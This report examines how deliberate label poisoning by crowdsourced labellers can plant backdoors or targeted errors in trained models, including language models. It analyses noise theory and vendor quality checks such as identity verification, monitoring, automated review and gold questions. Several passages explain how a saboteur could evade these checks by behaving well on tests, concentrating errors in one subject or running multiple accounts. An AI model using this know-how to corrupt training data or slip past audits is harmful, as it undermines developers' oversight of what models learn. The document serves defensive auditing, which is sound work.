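# Auditing crowdsourced training labels when some labellers poison them on purpose

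## Honest mistakes and deliberate poisoning

Crowdsourced labelling is the practice of paying many people in different places to label the items from which a machine-learning system learns. An item may be a photograph, a user's comment or a pair of chatbot replies, and its label is the answer a person gives, such as "cat", "abusive" or "the first reply is better". An item and its label together make one training example. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied the roughly 14 million annotations in ImageNet, a collection of photographs behind much of the progress in computer vision. Developers of large language models also use crowdsourced labels to tune how a model behaves.

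A labeller is a person who assigns labels, ratings or answers, or an AI system that person uses to do so. Buyers check labellers' work with methods such as hidden test questions, agreement scores and sample inspections. These checks mostly suit labellers who make honest mistakes, and work much less well on those who want the finished model to misbehave. A poisoned label is one that somebody makes wrong on purpose to change what a trained model does.

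### From labels to a model

In the simplest account of training, called empirical risk minimisation, the learner has a set of candidate rules, each of which gives an answer for every possible item, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Training a neural network works in roughly the same way, with software repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers to shrink the gap between its outputs and the labels. In both cases, the labels are the only source of information about the right answers, so if most of the labels for some kind of item are wrong, the best-fitting rule is wrong for those items too.

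One person's label is unreliable because people get tired and some items are hard. So buyers often send the same item to several labellers and combine their answers into one label, which is called aggregation. The obvious method is majority vote. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it implicitly treats all labellers as equally reliable and their mistakes as unrelated, and that buyers cannot afford to send every item to everybody. Many items therefore have too few labels for a reliable vote.

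### Three kinds of bad label

Some bad labels are honest mistakes by labellers who tried to answer correctly, perhaps because the photograph was blurred or the instructions were vague. Others come from people who only want the fee, and who click through quickly or let a script or chatbot answer for them. A third kind is sabotage, where a labeller deliberately gives bad labels to change how the model turns out. One rater has reported deliberately choosing the worst answers.

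For an auditor, honest, careless and malicious labellers differ in where their errors fall. Honest errors cluster on hard items. Careless errors fall almost anywhere, because the labeller is hardly reading. Saboteurs put errors wherever it suits their aims, which may mean mislabelling a few easy items in a long run of excellent work.

Research papers often draw the line between honest and malicious labellers differently. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) sorts labellers into good, random and malicious, and its malicious group includes anyone who misunderstands the task and so gives the opposite of the right answer. In its simulations, a good labeller gets less than 35% of items wrong, a random one 35% to 65%, and a malicious one more than 65%. On a yes-or-no task, a labeller who is wrong 95% of the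 time provides as much information as one who is right 95% of the time, and one version of the method reverses such a labeller's answers. But these categories are based on error rate, and a saboteur doesn't need a high one. A labeller who answers 97% of items correctly and carefully chooses which 3% to get wrong would count as good.

### What a hostile labeller controls, and what for

A hostile labeller controls only the answers to the items the platform sends them. With several accounts or help from a few friends, they can control more answers and make them match. They cannot change the rest of the dataset or the training process. On most tasks they do not write the items either, but on tasks that ask for written answers, they supply much of the training example.

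Some aims take more work than others. General damage, which makes a model worse at everything, takes many bad labels, and whoever tests the model will probably notice. A narrower aim is to cause errors on chosen items, so that a moderation filter, for example, works well except on insults aimed at one group. A backdoor is narrower still. It is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. A model can have a high attack success rate and still do well on every ordinary test, because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger.

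### The confusion matrix and three assumptions

Auditors usually summarise a labeller in a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true label, the probability that the labeller reports each possible label. If the task is to spot abusive comments, the matrix might look like this:

| | Comment is abusive | Comment is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller reports "abusive" | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Labeller reports "harmless" | 0.05 | 0.98 |

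Each column adds up to 1, and a perfect labeller would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the matrix distinguishes a labeller who lets abuse through from one who wrongly marks harmless comments as abusive. An important limit here is that the probabilities depend only on an item's true label in the standard model, which Dawid and Skene introduced in the 1970s and Ibrahim and colleagues describe. Suppose a labeller sees 1,000 abusive comments and marks 50 of them "harmless". The matrix is the one above whether those 50 are scattered slips or all attacks on the same politician.

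Three assumptions hold this picture of honest labelling together, and poisoning can break each of them.

*Independent errors.* Given an item's true label, one labeller's mistake carries no information about another's. In symbols, for labellers A and B,

Pr(A reports a and B reports b | true label) = Pr(A reports a | true label) × Pr(B reports b | true label).

Majority voting reduces errors when labellers make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no task, if three labellers each err on 5% of items, independently, the majority is wrong on only about 0.7% of them. If one person runs all three accounts and gives the same wrong answers from each, the mistakes are no longer independent, and the majority is wrong on 5% of items again.

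*Same conduct when checked.* A labeller is as accurate on unchecked items as on checked ones:

Pr(correct | checked) = Pr(correct | unchecked).

A labeller's score on test questions reflects the quality of their other labels only if they take the same care over both. This assumption fails when a labeller recognises a test item from last week and takes care over that one alone.

A dataset with a low overall error rate can still do significant damage if the errors create a backdoor. Researchers have built one by altering 3% of a dataset's labels and nothing else. With a backdoor, the harm is not proportional to the number of errors, so halving the errors won't necessarily halve the harm.

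The assumptions can also fail without malice. For example, a misleading photograph can fool three honest labellers in the same way. But honest labellers break the assumptions accidentally and in scattered places, while a saboteur can look for a place where breaking them helps the attack.

### When the errors are random

Learning theory has a precise account of how much the source of the errors matters. Its usual setting is the probably approximately correct model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner sees random examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule whose error on fresh items is below a tolerance ε. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the model with a new customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. The official searches every traveller for a while, then settles on a rule. A tolerance of ε = 0.2 means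 the rule may misjudge up to a fifth of travellers, and δ = 0.02 means the training period should fail to yield such a rule no more than one time in fifty.

Now let some searches go wrong. Angluin and Laird suppose that each example, independently of all the others, arrives with its label reversed with probability η. At η = 1/2 the labels are coin flips and nobody can learn anything. Below 1/2, they proved, learning stays possible, and the reason takes only a line or two of algebra. Take a candidate rule whose true error rate is R. It disagrees with a noisy label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, which happens with probability R(1 − η), or because the rule is right and the label wrong, with probability (1 − R)η. Adding the two gives

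disagreement = η + R(1 − 2η).

So every rule's score gets worse, but the order of the rules stays the same. The true rule has R = 0 and disagrees at rate η; any rule with error ε or more disagrees at least ε(1 − 2η) more often. The learner only needs enough examples to see that gap. Since the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with one over its square, noise multiplies the bill by about 1/(1 − 2η)². Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full bound for a finite stock of N candidate rules, one of them true. It is enough to have

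m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. With a million candidate rules, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that comes to about 350,000 examples with clean labels, 970,000 when a fifth of the labels are wrong, and 8.8 million when two fifths are. These are sufficient numbers, and a sharper analysis by Laird needs fewer. Still, the lesson for a buyer of labels is cheerful. Random errors cost money, and more data pays for them.

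Angluin and Laird also give a small example of how this fails. There are two kinds of item, one rare (10% of the data) and one common, and the correct label for both is "yes". Labellers get the rare kind wrong 60% of the time and the common kind wrong 48% of the time, so the overall error rate is 49.2%, below a half. Yet the rule that best fits the labels assigns "no" to the rare kind, because most of its labels are "no". If labellers made no mistakes on the common kind, the overall error rate would be only 6%, and the model would still be wrong on the whole rare 10%. Honest mistakes are enough to cause this if they are concentrated in one kind of item.

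### When an opponent chooses them

In 1985, Valiant suggested a harsher model called malicious noise. Each example has probability η of going to an adversary, who may replace both the item and its label with anything. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), however much data and computing time it has.

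For ε = 1% the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. Diochnos gives a version of the proof that needs only two items. Item u makes up 99% of the honest data and item v the remaining 1%, and the learner knows the right label for u but not for v. On each of its turns, the adversary inserts a copy of v with the wrong label. In a million examples the learner then sees about 980,200 copies of u, 9,900 copies of v with the right label and 9,900 with the wrong one. The data would look the same if the other label were the right one for v, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of 1%. Random label flips at the same 0.99% rate would leave about 10,000 copies of v with only about 99 mislabelled, so the right label would be obvious.

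The limit applies only to a model that always gives the same answer to the same item. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that a model which may answer partly at random can halve the unavoidable error, here from 1% to about 0.5%. Such a model would toss a coin on item v. The opponent would still have an effect that random flips at this rate would not.

A more serious objection, for an audit of labels, is that the adversary in the proof invents examples, which someone who sorts photographs cannot do. How much it helps to confine the adversary to labels depends on who picks the items to corrupt. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples from one who sees the whole dataset before choosing the subset.

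An opponent who can change only labels, but can choose which ones, needs to corrupt fewer labels than the opponent in the proof. Item v has 10,000 copies in a million clean examples. Relabelling 5,000 of them produces the same deadlock by corrupting 0.5% of the dataset instead of 0.99%, because each change removes a true label as well as adding a false one. Diochnos reaches the same figure for a less artificial class of rules, where corrupting slightly more than ε/2 of the labels is enough to force an error of at least ε on a learner that picks the best-fitting rule.

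The result reverses if chance picks the items. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan for an adversary who controls each label with probability η < 1/2 and may flip it or leave it alone. The number of examples that suffices against random flips also suffices against this adversary. Suppose all the labels the adversary controls start out flipped, and the adversary restores some of them. Each restored label removes one disagreement with the true rule and at most one with any rival, so restoring labels never improves a rival's fit relative to the true rule's.

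This second case resembles a labelling platform. If a hostile labeller holds 5% of the work, each item gets one label, the platform deals items out at random and everyone else answers correctly, then the labeller is Sloan's adversary with η = 5%. A model that meets the theorem's guarantee can still contain a backdoor, mainly because the guarantee bounds the average error over ordinary items, which a backdoor barely changes. A guarantee with an error tolerance of ε = 1% doesn't rule out an attack on one item in ten thousand, and tightening ε to 0.01% takes about a hundred times as many examples even if the requirement grows only as 1/ε, as in Laird's sharper analysis. The comparison also assumes that items are dealt out at random. If a buyer instead routes every comment in one language to a handful of speakers, a single labeller may hold most of the labels for that kind of item, and can then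 choose among them much as the stronger opponent does.

An error rate alone is a poor measure of the danger. If one label in a hundred is wrong, the errors may do little harm, or they may be enough for someone to control the model's answer on a chosen subject. An auditor who relies on any check of labels therefore needs to ask what result the check would have given if an attacker had planted the same number of errors.

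## How labelling companies check workers and report quality

AI developers buy many of their labels from specialist vendors, which recruit the labellers, give them the developer's items to label and deliver the finished work. A vendor typically tests applicants and confirms their identity, monitors them as they work, has other people or software review their answers, and sends faulty items back to be redone. The buyer then accepts or rejects the delivery. Many of these checks assess only the labeller, not the labels, so a saboteur who uses their real identity and works steadily passes them.

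### Admission

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how Mercor recruited a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya. Mercor sells training data to AI developers and says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. An AI interviewer first asked Katya specific questions about her CV over webcam. A few weeks later she received an offer, on condition that she sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

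Her first project, writing questions and ideal answers for a chatbot, stopped after two days. Mercor then offered her work rating real conversations between users and a chatbot, with an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed the contract. An interview about someone's career as a writer gives little evidence of how well they will rate conversations, and none of what they want the model to do.

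Other vendors describe heavier identity checks. According to TELUS Digital's *Fraud prevention best practices when crowdsourcing AI data*, the company checks applicants' ID documents, screens them for money laundering and uses facial recognition with live video selfies. Once people start work, it monitors their internet addresses for changes of location and makes them verify their identity again. More than 900,000 freelancers work for the US vendor Scale AI through its platform Outlier, which has workers submit their documents and a video of their face to the identity firm Persona, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026).

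These checks help prevent collusion because they make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. Suppose a project has 1,000 accounts and sends each item to three of them at random. Someone with one account can never outvote the other two labellers, but someone with 40 accounts holds at least two of the three votes on about 0.46% of items, or some 4,600 in every million. That is a small share of the dataset, but a backdoor doesn't need a large one.

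An identity check can confirm that 40 accounts belong to 40 real people, but it can't show whether those people have agreed on their answers. Applicants know that a qualification test decides whether they get the job, so the result shows how well they work when somebody is checking. A company that uses the result to predict the quality of their later labels assumes that they will work the same way unchecked, but a saboteur has the most reason to behave well during the test.

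People who hire on open marketplaces often screen workers by their past record instead of testing them. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether one short text was consistent with the facts in another. They admitted only workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who had at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%. The work these workers delivered, discussed below, is a useful test of the filter.

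### Monitoring working time

Vendors also record how people work. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's data protection law, which it announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole session. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. In early November, Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) pointed out that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

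Workers told Eastern Eye that software captured screenshots during tasks, but a source told the outlet that the aim was accurate payment. Timing data can expose careless work. Nahum and colleagues allowed six minutes per task. Submissions took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average and approved ones took 3 minutes, so rejected ones must have averaged roughly 1 minute 40 seconds.

Keystroke logs and working times can expose a worker who rushes, but they look ordinary for a saboteur who reads each item properly and deliberately mislabels a few. Monitoring might still catch several accounts with suspiciously similar sessions, or an account that changes hands. For a lone saboteur on a genuine account, the useful evidence is in the labels.

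### Review and rework

At Mercor, Katya's tasks each took hours, and other workers then reviewed them. Scale AI now uses software for much of this review. *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale*, a June 2026 company post by Scale AI's researchers, describes checks at three levels.

At the first level, Scale AI checks individual tasks with a system called Archie. Its AI agents compare every annotation with the project's quality rules, while human experts handle edge cases and set the standards. Scale AI tunes the agents' prompts on a calibration set of ideal examples and requires Archie to match expert human reviewers on pre-delivery checks before putting it into use. Because Archie checks every annotation, it can catch bad labels that would fall outside a sample.

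An automated judge can also miss a bad label when the label breaks no written rule. Marking an abusive comment "harmless" does break a rule, and a competent judge should notice. But a labeller choosing between two acceptable chatbot replies may break no rule, even by always preferring the one that favours a particular company. If one system reviews every item, it will also tend to repeat its mistakes on similar items, and running it again adds little because the errors are not independent. A judge could match the experts on 98% of a test set, an excellent average, and still have most of its failures in one subject.

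The second level is the dataset as a whole. Scale AI measures qualities such as topic variety, task difficulty and how natural the text is, and combines them into a score meant to predict how much the data will improve a customer's model. This helps find gaps, which can spoil a dataset even when every label is right. A few hundred poisoned labels in a large dataset would hardly change such a score, because they leave the topics, difficulty and style almost unchanged.

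At the third level, Scale AI assesses the labeller. Software estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a response, looks for odd patterns in how a person uses the platform, and filters out gibberish. Another model matches people to projects using their background, skills and earlier work. The company's example is a contributor with a computer science degree who starts on basic coding evaluations and moves to more complex ones after doing well.

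Matching people to work they understand should reduce honest mistakes. However, random assignment limits what one hostile labeller can do, and matching removes that protection. It also lets a specialist get more items of one kind by building up a good record. An auditor should therefore ask what share of the items in each subject or language the busiest labellers handle. A labeller with a tiny share of the whole dataset can still handle more than half of the questions about one programming library.

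TELUS Digital's guidance, by contrast, is mostly about accounts. The company warns of people who sell accounts, run several at once or lie about their credentials. It recommends giving workers the least access they need and automatically suspending accounts when their location looks wrong. It is also more direct than Scale AI about sabotage. It names data poisoning as a threat, giving the example of a website classifier that labels a gambling site as children's entertainment, and admits that qualification tests, gold questions and models of worker reliability "may fall short when dealing with sophisticated adversaries".

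TELUS Digital mainly recommends identity and location checks, though it says that it also monitors task accuracy. A malicious labeller who gives their real identity and location passes most of these checks. Neither company's document reports an experiment in which staff planted wrong labels and counted how many the system caught. Such an experiment would be the most direct evidence a vendor could offer.

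When a reviewer finds a fault, the item usually goes back for rework. Nahum and colleagues returned rejected items to the pool to be labelled again, and needed about five rounds to get three acceptable answers for each. Rework improves the final dataset but can erase the record of who gave the original wrong answer. A buyer who wants to investigate later needs the first answer, the final answer, and the identities of the labeller and the reviewer for every item. The reviewer's identity matters because a hostile reviewer can change a correct label to a wrong one and leave the labeller with the blame.

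### What "97% accepted on first pass" means

Scale AI reports that the AI labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. It is tempting to read this as an error rate of 3%, but the figure depends on two unknowns besides the quality of the data. Let p be the share of delivered items that are wrong, d the share of those wrong items that the buyer catches, and f the share of good items that the buyer rejects by mistake. Then

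first-pass acceptance = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d).

If the buyer never rejects a good item, f is zero and the 3% of rejected items equals p × d. The same 97% then fits very different datasets:

| Share of wrong items the buyer catches | Wrong items in the delivery | Wrong items among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0% |
| 50% | 6% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 12% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 27.8% |

The error could also be lower than 3%, if some rejected items were correct. Scale AI's post gives no figure for d or f, and doesn't specify whether the 97% counts single items or whole batches, or over what period. So the number measures how often customers were satisfied on delivery. That matters commercially and is probably related to quality, but an auditor can't convert it into accuracy.

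The acceptance rate is even less useful for detecting poisoned labels. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 bad labels in a delivery of a million. Even if the buyer detects and rejects every one, the rate falls only from 97% to 96.9%, which nobody would notice. If the buyer catches none of them, the rate doesn't fall at all.

The Mechanical Turk job shows how much acceptance and accuracy can differ. An approval rate is also an acceptance figure, since it measures how much of a worker's output earlier buyers accepted, and every worker on the job had a rate of at least 97%. Nahum and colleagues read each submission by hand, along with a short explanation the worker had to write. They rejected 1,163 submissions and approved 1,200, a rejection rate of 49.2%. The main reasons were explanations with no real content, explanations that contradicted the label, and text obviously copied from elsewhere,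 sometimes from the item itself.

The 1,200 approved labels were poor too, even though a careful reading of the explanations had removed the people who were plainly not trying. The three people who labelled each item agreed little more often than chance, and their majority vote was close to random when compared with experts' answers. Of the texts that all three called consistent with the facts, 37.9% were inconsistent.

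Nahum and colleagues deliberately chose ordinary crowd workers, from the cheap end of the market, to contrast them with experts. In another dataset they examined, whose creators had required workers to have 10,000 approved tasks, the workers agreed with one another far better. They also found that people who labelled many items were more accurate than those who stopped after a few. Commercial vendors that train their labellers may do much better. Still, the example shows that a buyer's approval does not guarantee accurate labels, even when the buyer has read every submission.

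### Quality practice in published datasets

Commercial datasets are mostly secret, so the best broad evidence on checking comes from published research datasets. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) collected 591 papers that introduced text datasets, including 314 in which people had labelled or validated the data. Klie and colleagues judged the quality management good or excellent in most of the papers they annotated, and subpar in 30%.

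Some of the weaknesses found in the survey would hamper any audit. Authors often reported an agreement score without interpreting it, and estimated error rates from samples too small to support a conclusion. Few mentioned training their labellers or running a pilot study. Most combined answers by majority vote, and authors reported using a statistical method to estimate each labeller's reliability for only three datasets. The survey covers only what authors reported, so some teams may have done more. It also covers research published before the current boom in expert labelling, and includes little direct information about Scale AI or Mercor.

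Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches. A team labels a small batch, measures its quality, and retrains people or rewrites the instructions before moving on. This protects well against misunderstandings, which show up early and repeat. But Klie and colleagues also suggest using larger batches and lighter checks once a project has settled down, and a saboteur can wait until then. A team could cheaply keep some heavy checks at random points late in the project.

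Many wrong labels get through even honest processes. Klie and colleagues list estimates of 5.8% wrong labels in ImageNet, 6.1% in the test portion of a well-known collection for recognising names in text, and 23.9% in a collection for extracting relations between people and organisations. More recently, Nahum and colleagues had language models label 160 items from each of four datasets used to test whether text is factually consistent. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, settled every case where the models disagreed with the original label. They found errors in 6.2%, 8.1%, 16.9% and 21.2% of the items. These are probably underestimates, because nobody rechecked items where the models and the original label agreed, and both could be wrong.

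Error rates like these make sabotage easy to hide. In a dataset with 6% honest errors, adding 0.1% deliberate errors does not noticeably change the total, and any that anyone finds look like honest mistakes.

### Dishonest work on record

The best-documented kind of cheating at present is labellers getting a chatbot to do their work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described what happens when those contractors cheat. According to an internal document, OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that it is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor,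 which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes people when it confirms they have done so.

The instructions forbid reviewers to use AI, even to translate or polish their comments. Reviewers also may not use software that claims to detect AI writing, on the grounds that it is unreliable. They look for repeated words, telltale punctuation and very fast work, and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must also keep their reasons from the person they suspect, because someone who knows the signs can hide them.

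Scale AI, by contrast, says its checks estimate the likelihood that a language model wrote a response. The two policies may conflict less than they seem to, because a weak detector can be useful for choosing what to examine more closely and still be a bad basis for dismissing someone. A buyer should still ask for the detector's error rates on recent models and on labellers writing in a second language.

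Labellers who use AI are usually trying to save effort, but they can still seriously damage an audit. If three people separately paste the same item into the same chatbot, the buyer pays for three opinions but gets only one. The labellers make the same mistakes without colluding, so the assumption that their errors are independent fails, and their high agreement looks like quality.

Earlier cheating was cruder. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises an investigation by the magazine *Inc.* into a Scale AI programme that supplied Google with training data between March 2023 and April 2024. According to internal documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager of a review queue said nobody verified the degrees that customers required, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's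 team. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Landymore gives no count of how much spam reached Google, so the public record doesn't settle the dispute.

People also trade accounts. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts for AI training work. About 40 were later removed for breaking the site's rules. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters joined such groups under false names and found that the main motive was pay. Vendors pay more in rich countries, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn more by using a European or American account and sharing the income with its owner. One man claimed to run a team of workers and said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

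Most of this evidence comes from people advertising an illegal service, so it needs some care. The reporters paid 100 dollars for an account and never received it. In another test, they stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they didn't learn whether the application would succeed. The blocked accounts suggest that the vendor's checks catch some of the trade. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts promptly, but it did not directly answer when asked whether the people doing the work are the people who signed up.

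### Sabotage and saving effort

Nearly all of this misconduct was meant to earn money or save effort. The dismissed contractors wanted to finish faster, the spammers wanted to be paid without doing the work, and the account traders wanted a higher wage. Nahum and colleagues rejected lazy or copied work and reported no sign that anyone had tried to influence a model.

The clearest exception is a contractor who rated answers for various AI companies and told Cox that they had sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training. At other times, they said, they paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers. Cox does not name the companies affected.

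That doubt is reasonable for the kind of sabotage described. Always choosing the worst answer makes the model worse without pushing it in any particular direction, and other raters' votes dilute the effect. It is also fairly easy to detect if several people rate the same items, because the saboteur would constantly disagree with the others. The same person concentrating on one subject would be harder to spot and could do more harm. Cox's report relies on the contractor's account and includes no measurement of the effect on any model.

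None of the reports described here traces a fault in a released model to a labeller who planted it, but this does not show that sabotage is rare. Reviewers look for haste, AI phrasing and nonsense, so their records give a minimum estimate of lazy work and very little information about sabotage. A careful saboteur shows none of these signs and would appear in the records, if at all, as a good worker with a few mistakes.

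The two problems also overlap in the trade in worker accounts. Most people who buy an account want the wages, but a saboteur could buy one to work under someone else's name and good record. A vendor that stops account trading for commercial reasons therefore also makes poisoning harder.

### What workers say about the checks

Some of labellers' complaints about quality control bear on whether it works. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study with the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those who work to an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% said they regularly get tasks they have not been adequately trained for. The study also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one of the ways workers lack control over their work.

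Pay adds to the pressure. The median wage in the survey was 15 dollars an hour, and two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier workers in several countries said their hours of training and meetings were mostly unpaid. Workers who lose money by reading the instructions properly have a reason to skip them. The resulting honest errors are likely to cluster in the hardest or newest type of task, where they can skew what a model learns much as deliberate errors would.

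Secret criteria can also harm honest workers. Suppose 500 of 10,000 workers use AI against the rules. If reviewers catch 80% of them and wrongly accuse 2% of everyone else, they accuse 400 guilty people and 190 innocent ones. Almost a third of the accusations are false, and the accused can't rebut them because nobody is allowed to explain the evidence. When an offence is uncommon, even a low error rate can make a large share of accusations false. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale AI also left publicly viewable spreadsheets that listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "low quality" and "cheating".

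Penalising people for departing from the more common answer is particularly risky on hard items, because the person who disagrees may be the one who read carefully. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, two of the authors acted as experts on 222 disputed items. They gave the same answer on 75.7% of the items before discussing them and on 93.2% afterwards. Of the answers they changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because one of them had spotted a contradiction that the other had missed.

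This matters for security as much as for fairness. Honest labellers who notice that other people's answers on some subject look strangely wrong give a vendor one of the few ways to detect poisoning that it doesn't have to build. If they lose their income for disagreeing, they will learn to go along with the others. A vendor can keep the signs it looks for secret and still have a second reviewer, who doesn't know the first decision, check the disputed work before anyone is dismissed.

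### Standards and laws

The main standards for labelling are voluntary. ISO/IEC 5259-4, an international framework for managing data quality in machine learning, was published in 2024 and includes guidance on how organisations should manage the labelling of training data. Its stated scope is data quality in general and doesn't mention deliberate corruption. China's national standard GB/T 45674-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, deals specifically with the security of labelling for generative AI. It covers labelling platforms, rules, staff and the checking of finished labels. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so on its own it can't compel a company to test for poisoning. Buyers can require such tests in their contracts with vendors.

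The EU's AI Act is binding for the systems it covers. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have suitable data governance, including for annotation and labelling. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 15 names data poisoning and requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It leaves the choice of measures open, so it doesn't specifically require anyone to plant false labels and count how many the checks find.

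As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and a year later to AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider should check which timetable applies to its system. Much of the work by OpenAI's contractors falls outside both articles because a general-purpose chatbot model is not in itself a high-risk system. The Act has separate rules for such models and requires adversarial testing of the most powerful ones. This testing examines how the finished model behaves, and it can miss a backdoor if no tester happens to use the trigger.

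## Hidden questions with known answers

Buyers test labellers by mixing gold questions, which are items with known answers, into ordinary work. These questions measure whether a labeller's answers are right, whereas identity checks and keystroke logs give only indirect evidence of good work.

### Quizzes, pass marks and dismissal

According to Appen's *Test Question Best Practices*, a help page from a large labelling company, a job should have 50 to 100 gold questions, and each labeller sees each one only once. A good gold question is hard enough to catch people who ignored the instructions and easy enough for those who followed them. If a question is partly subjective, several answers can count as correct. The correct answers should also vary, because if most were "yes", a labeller who always answered "yes" would score well.

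Labellers first meet gold questions in an entry quiz. Under the rules in Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, anyone who fails earns nothing and can never work on that job. Those who pass start on ordinary items, with one gold question on each page by default. The buyer sets a minimum accuracy, such as 70%. According to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*, the system removes any labeller whose score ever falls below that minimum and disregards all their answers.

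Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes two other settings that matter to an auditor. The first controls whether a labeller who misses a gold question sees the right answer and the reason for it. Normally they do, which teaches honest workers but also reveals that the item was a test, so the buyer can choose to hide the answer. The second setting decides what happens when a labeller runs out of gold questions. If a job has 100 of them, one on each page of ten items, a labeller runs out after 900 ordinary items. The buyer can then stop the labeller or let them continue unchecked, in which case the busiest labellers do the most unchecked work.

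Labellers can also contest a gold question. If the buyer corrects the answer or withdraws the question, the system recalculates everyone's score and lets back in anyone who failed because of that question.

Researchers often use a simpler test called an attention check, an item that tells the labeller which answer to choose. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three attention checks in every bundle of 30 posts about well-being and excluded the work of anyone who failed two. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but give no evidence of how well or how honestly the others judge distress.

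### How much a score proves

Suppose a labeller answers each gold question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and needs at least c right answers out of n. The chance of passing is

Pr(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = c to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. With a pass mark of 70%, rounded up to a whole question, this gives:

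| Labeller's true accuracy | 5 questions, 4 needed | 19 questions, 14 needed | 100 questions, 70 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 34% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 53% | 47% | 55% |
| 80% | 74% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A test of only five questions is unreliable. Someone who guesses at random on a yes-or-no task passes almost one time in five, and a decent labeller with 80% accuracy fails one time in four. With 19 questions, the decent labeller still fails 16% of the time. The risk is higher on a system that removes people whenever their running score falls too low, because a few early mistakes can get them removed.

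The score is also an imprecise estimate. A labeller who gets 18 of 19 right scores 95%, but the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from 74% to 99.9%. For 95 right answers out of 100, it runs from 89% to 98%. The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving its width takes about four times as many.

Every gold question also takes the place of an item the buyer needs labelled. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias and some random noise, and the buyer uses gold questions to estimate the bias and subtract it. If each worker answers ℓ items and k of them are gold, the expected squared error of the results is proportional to

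(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

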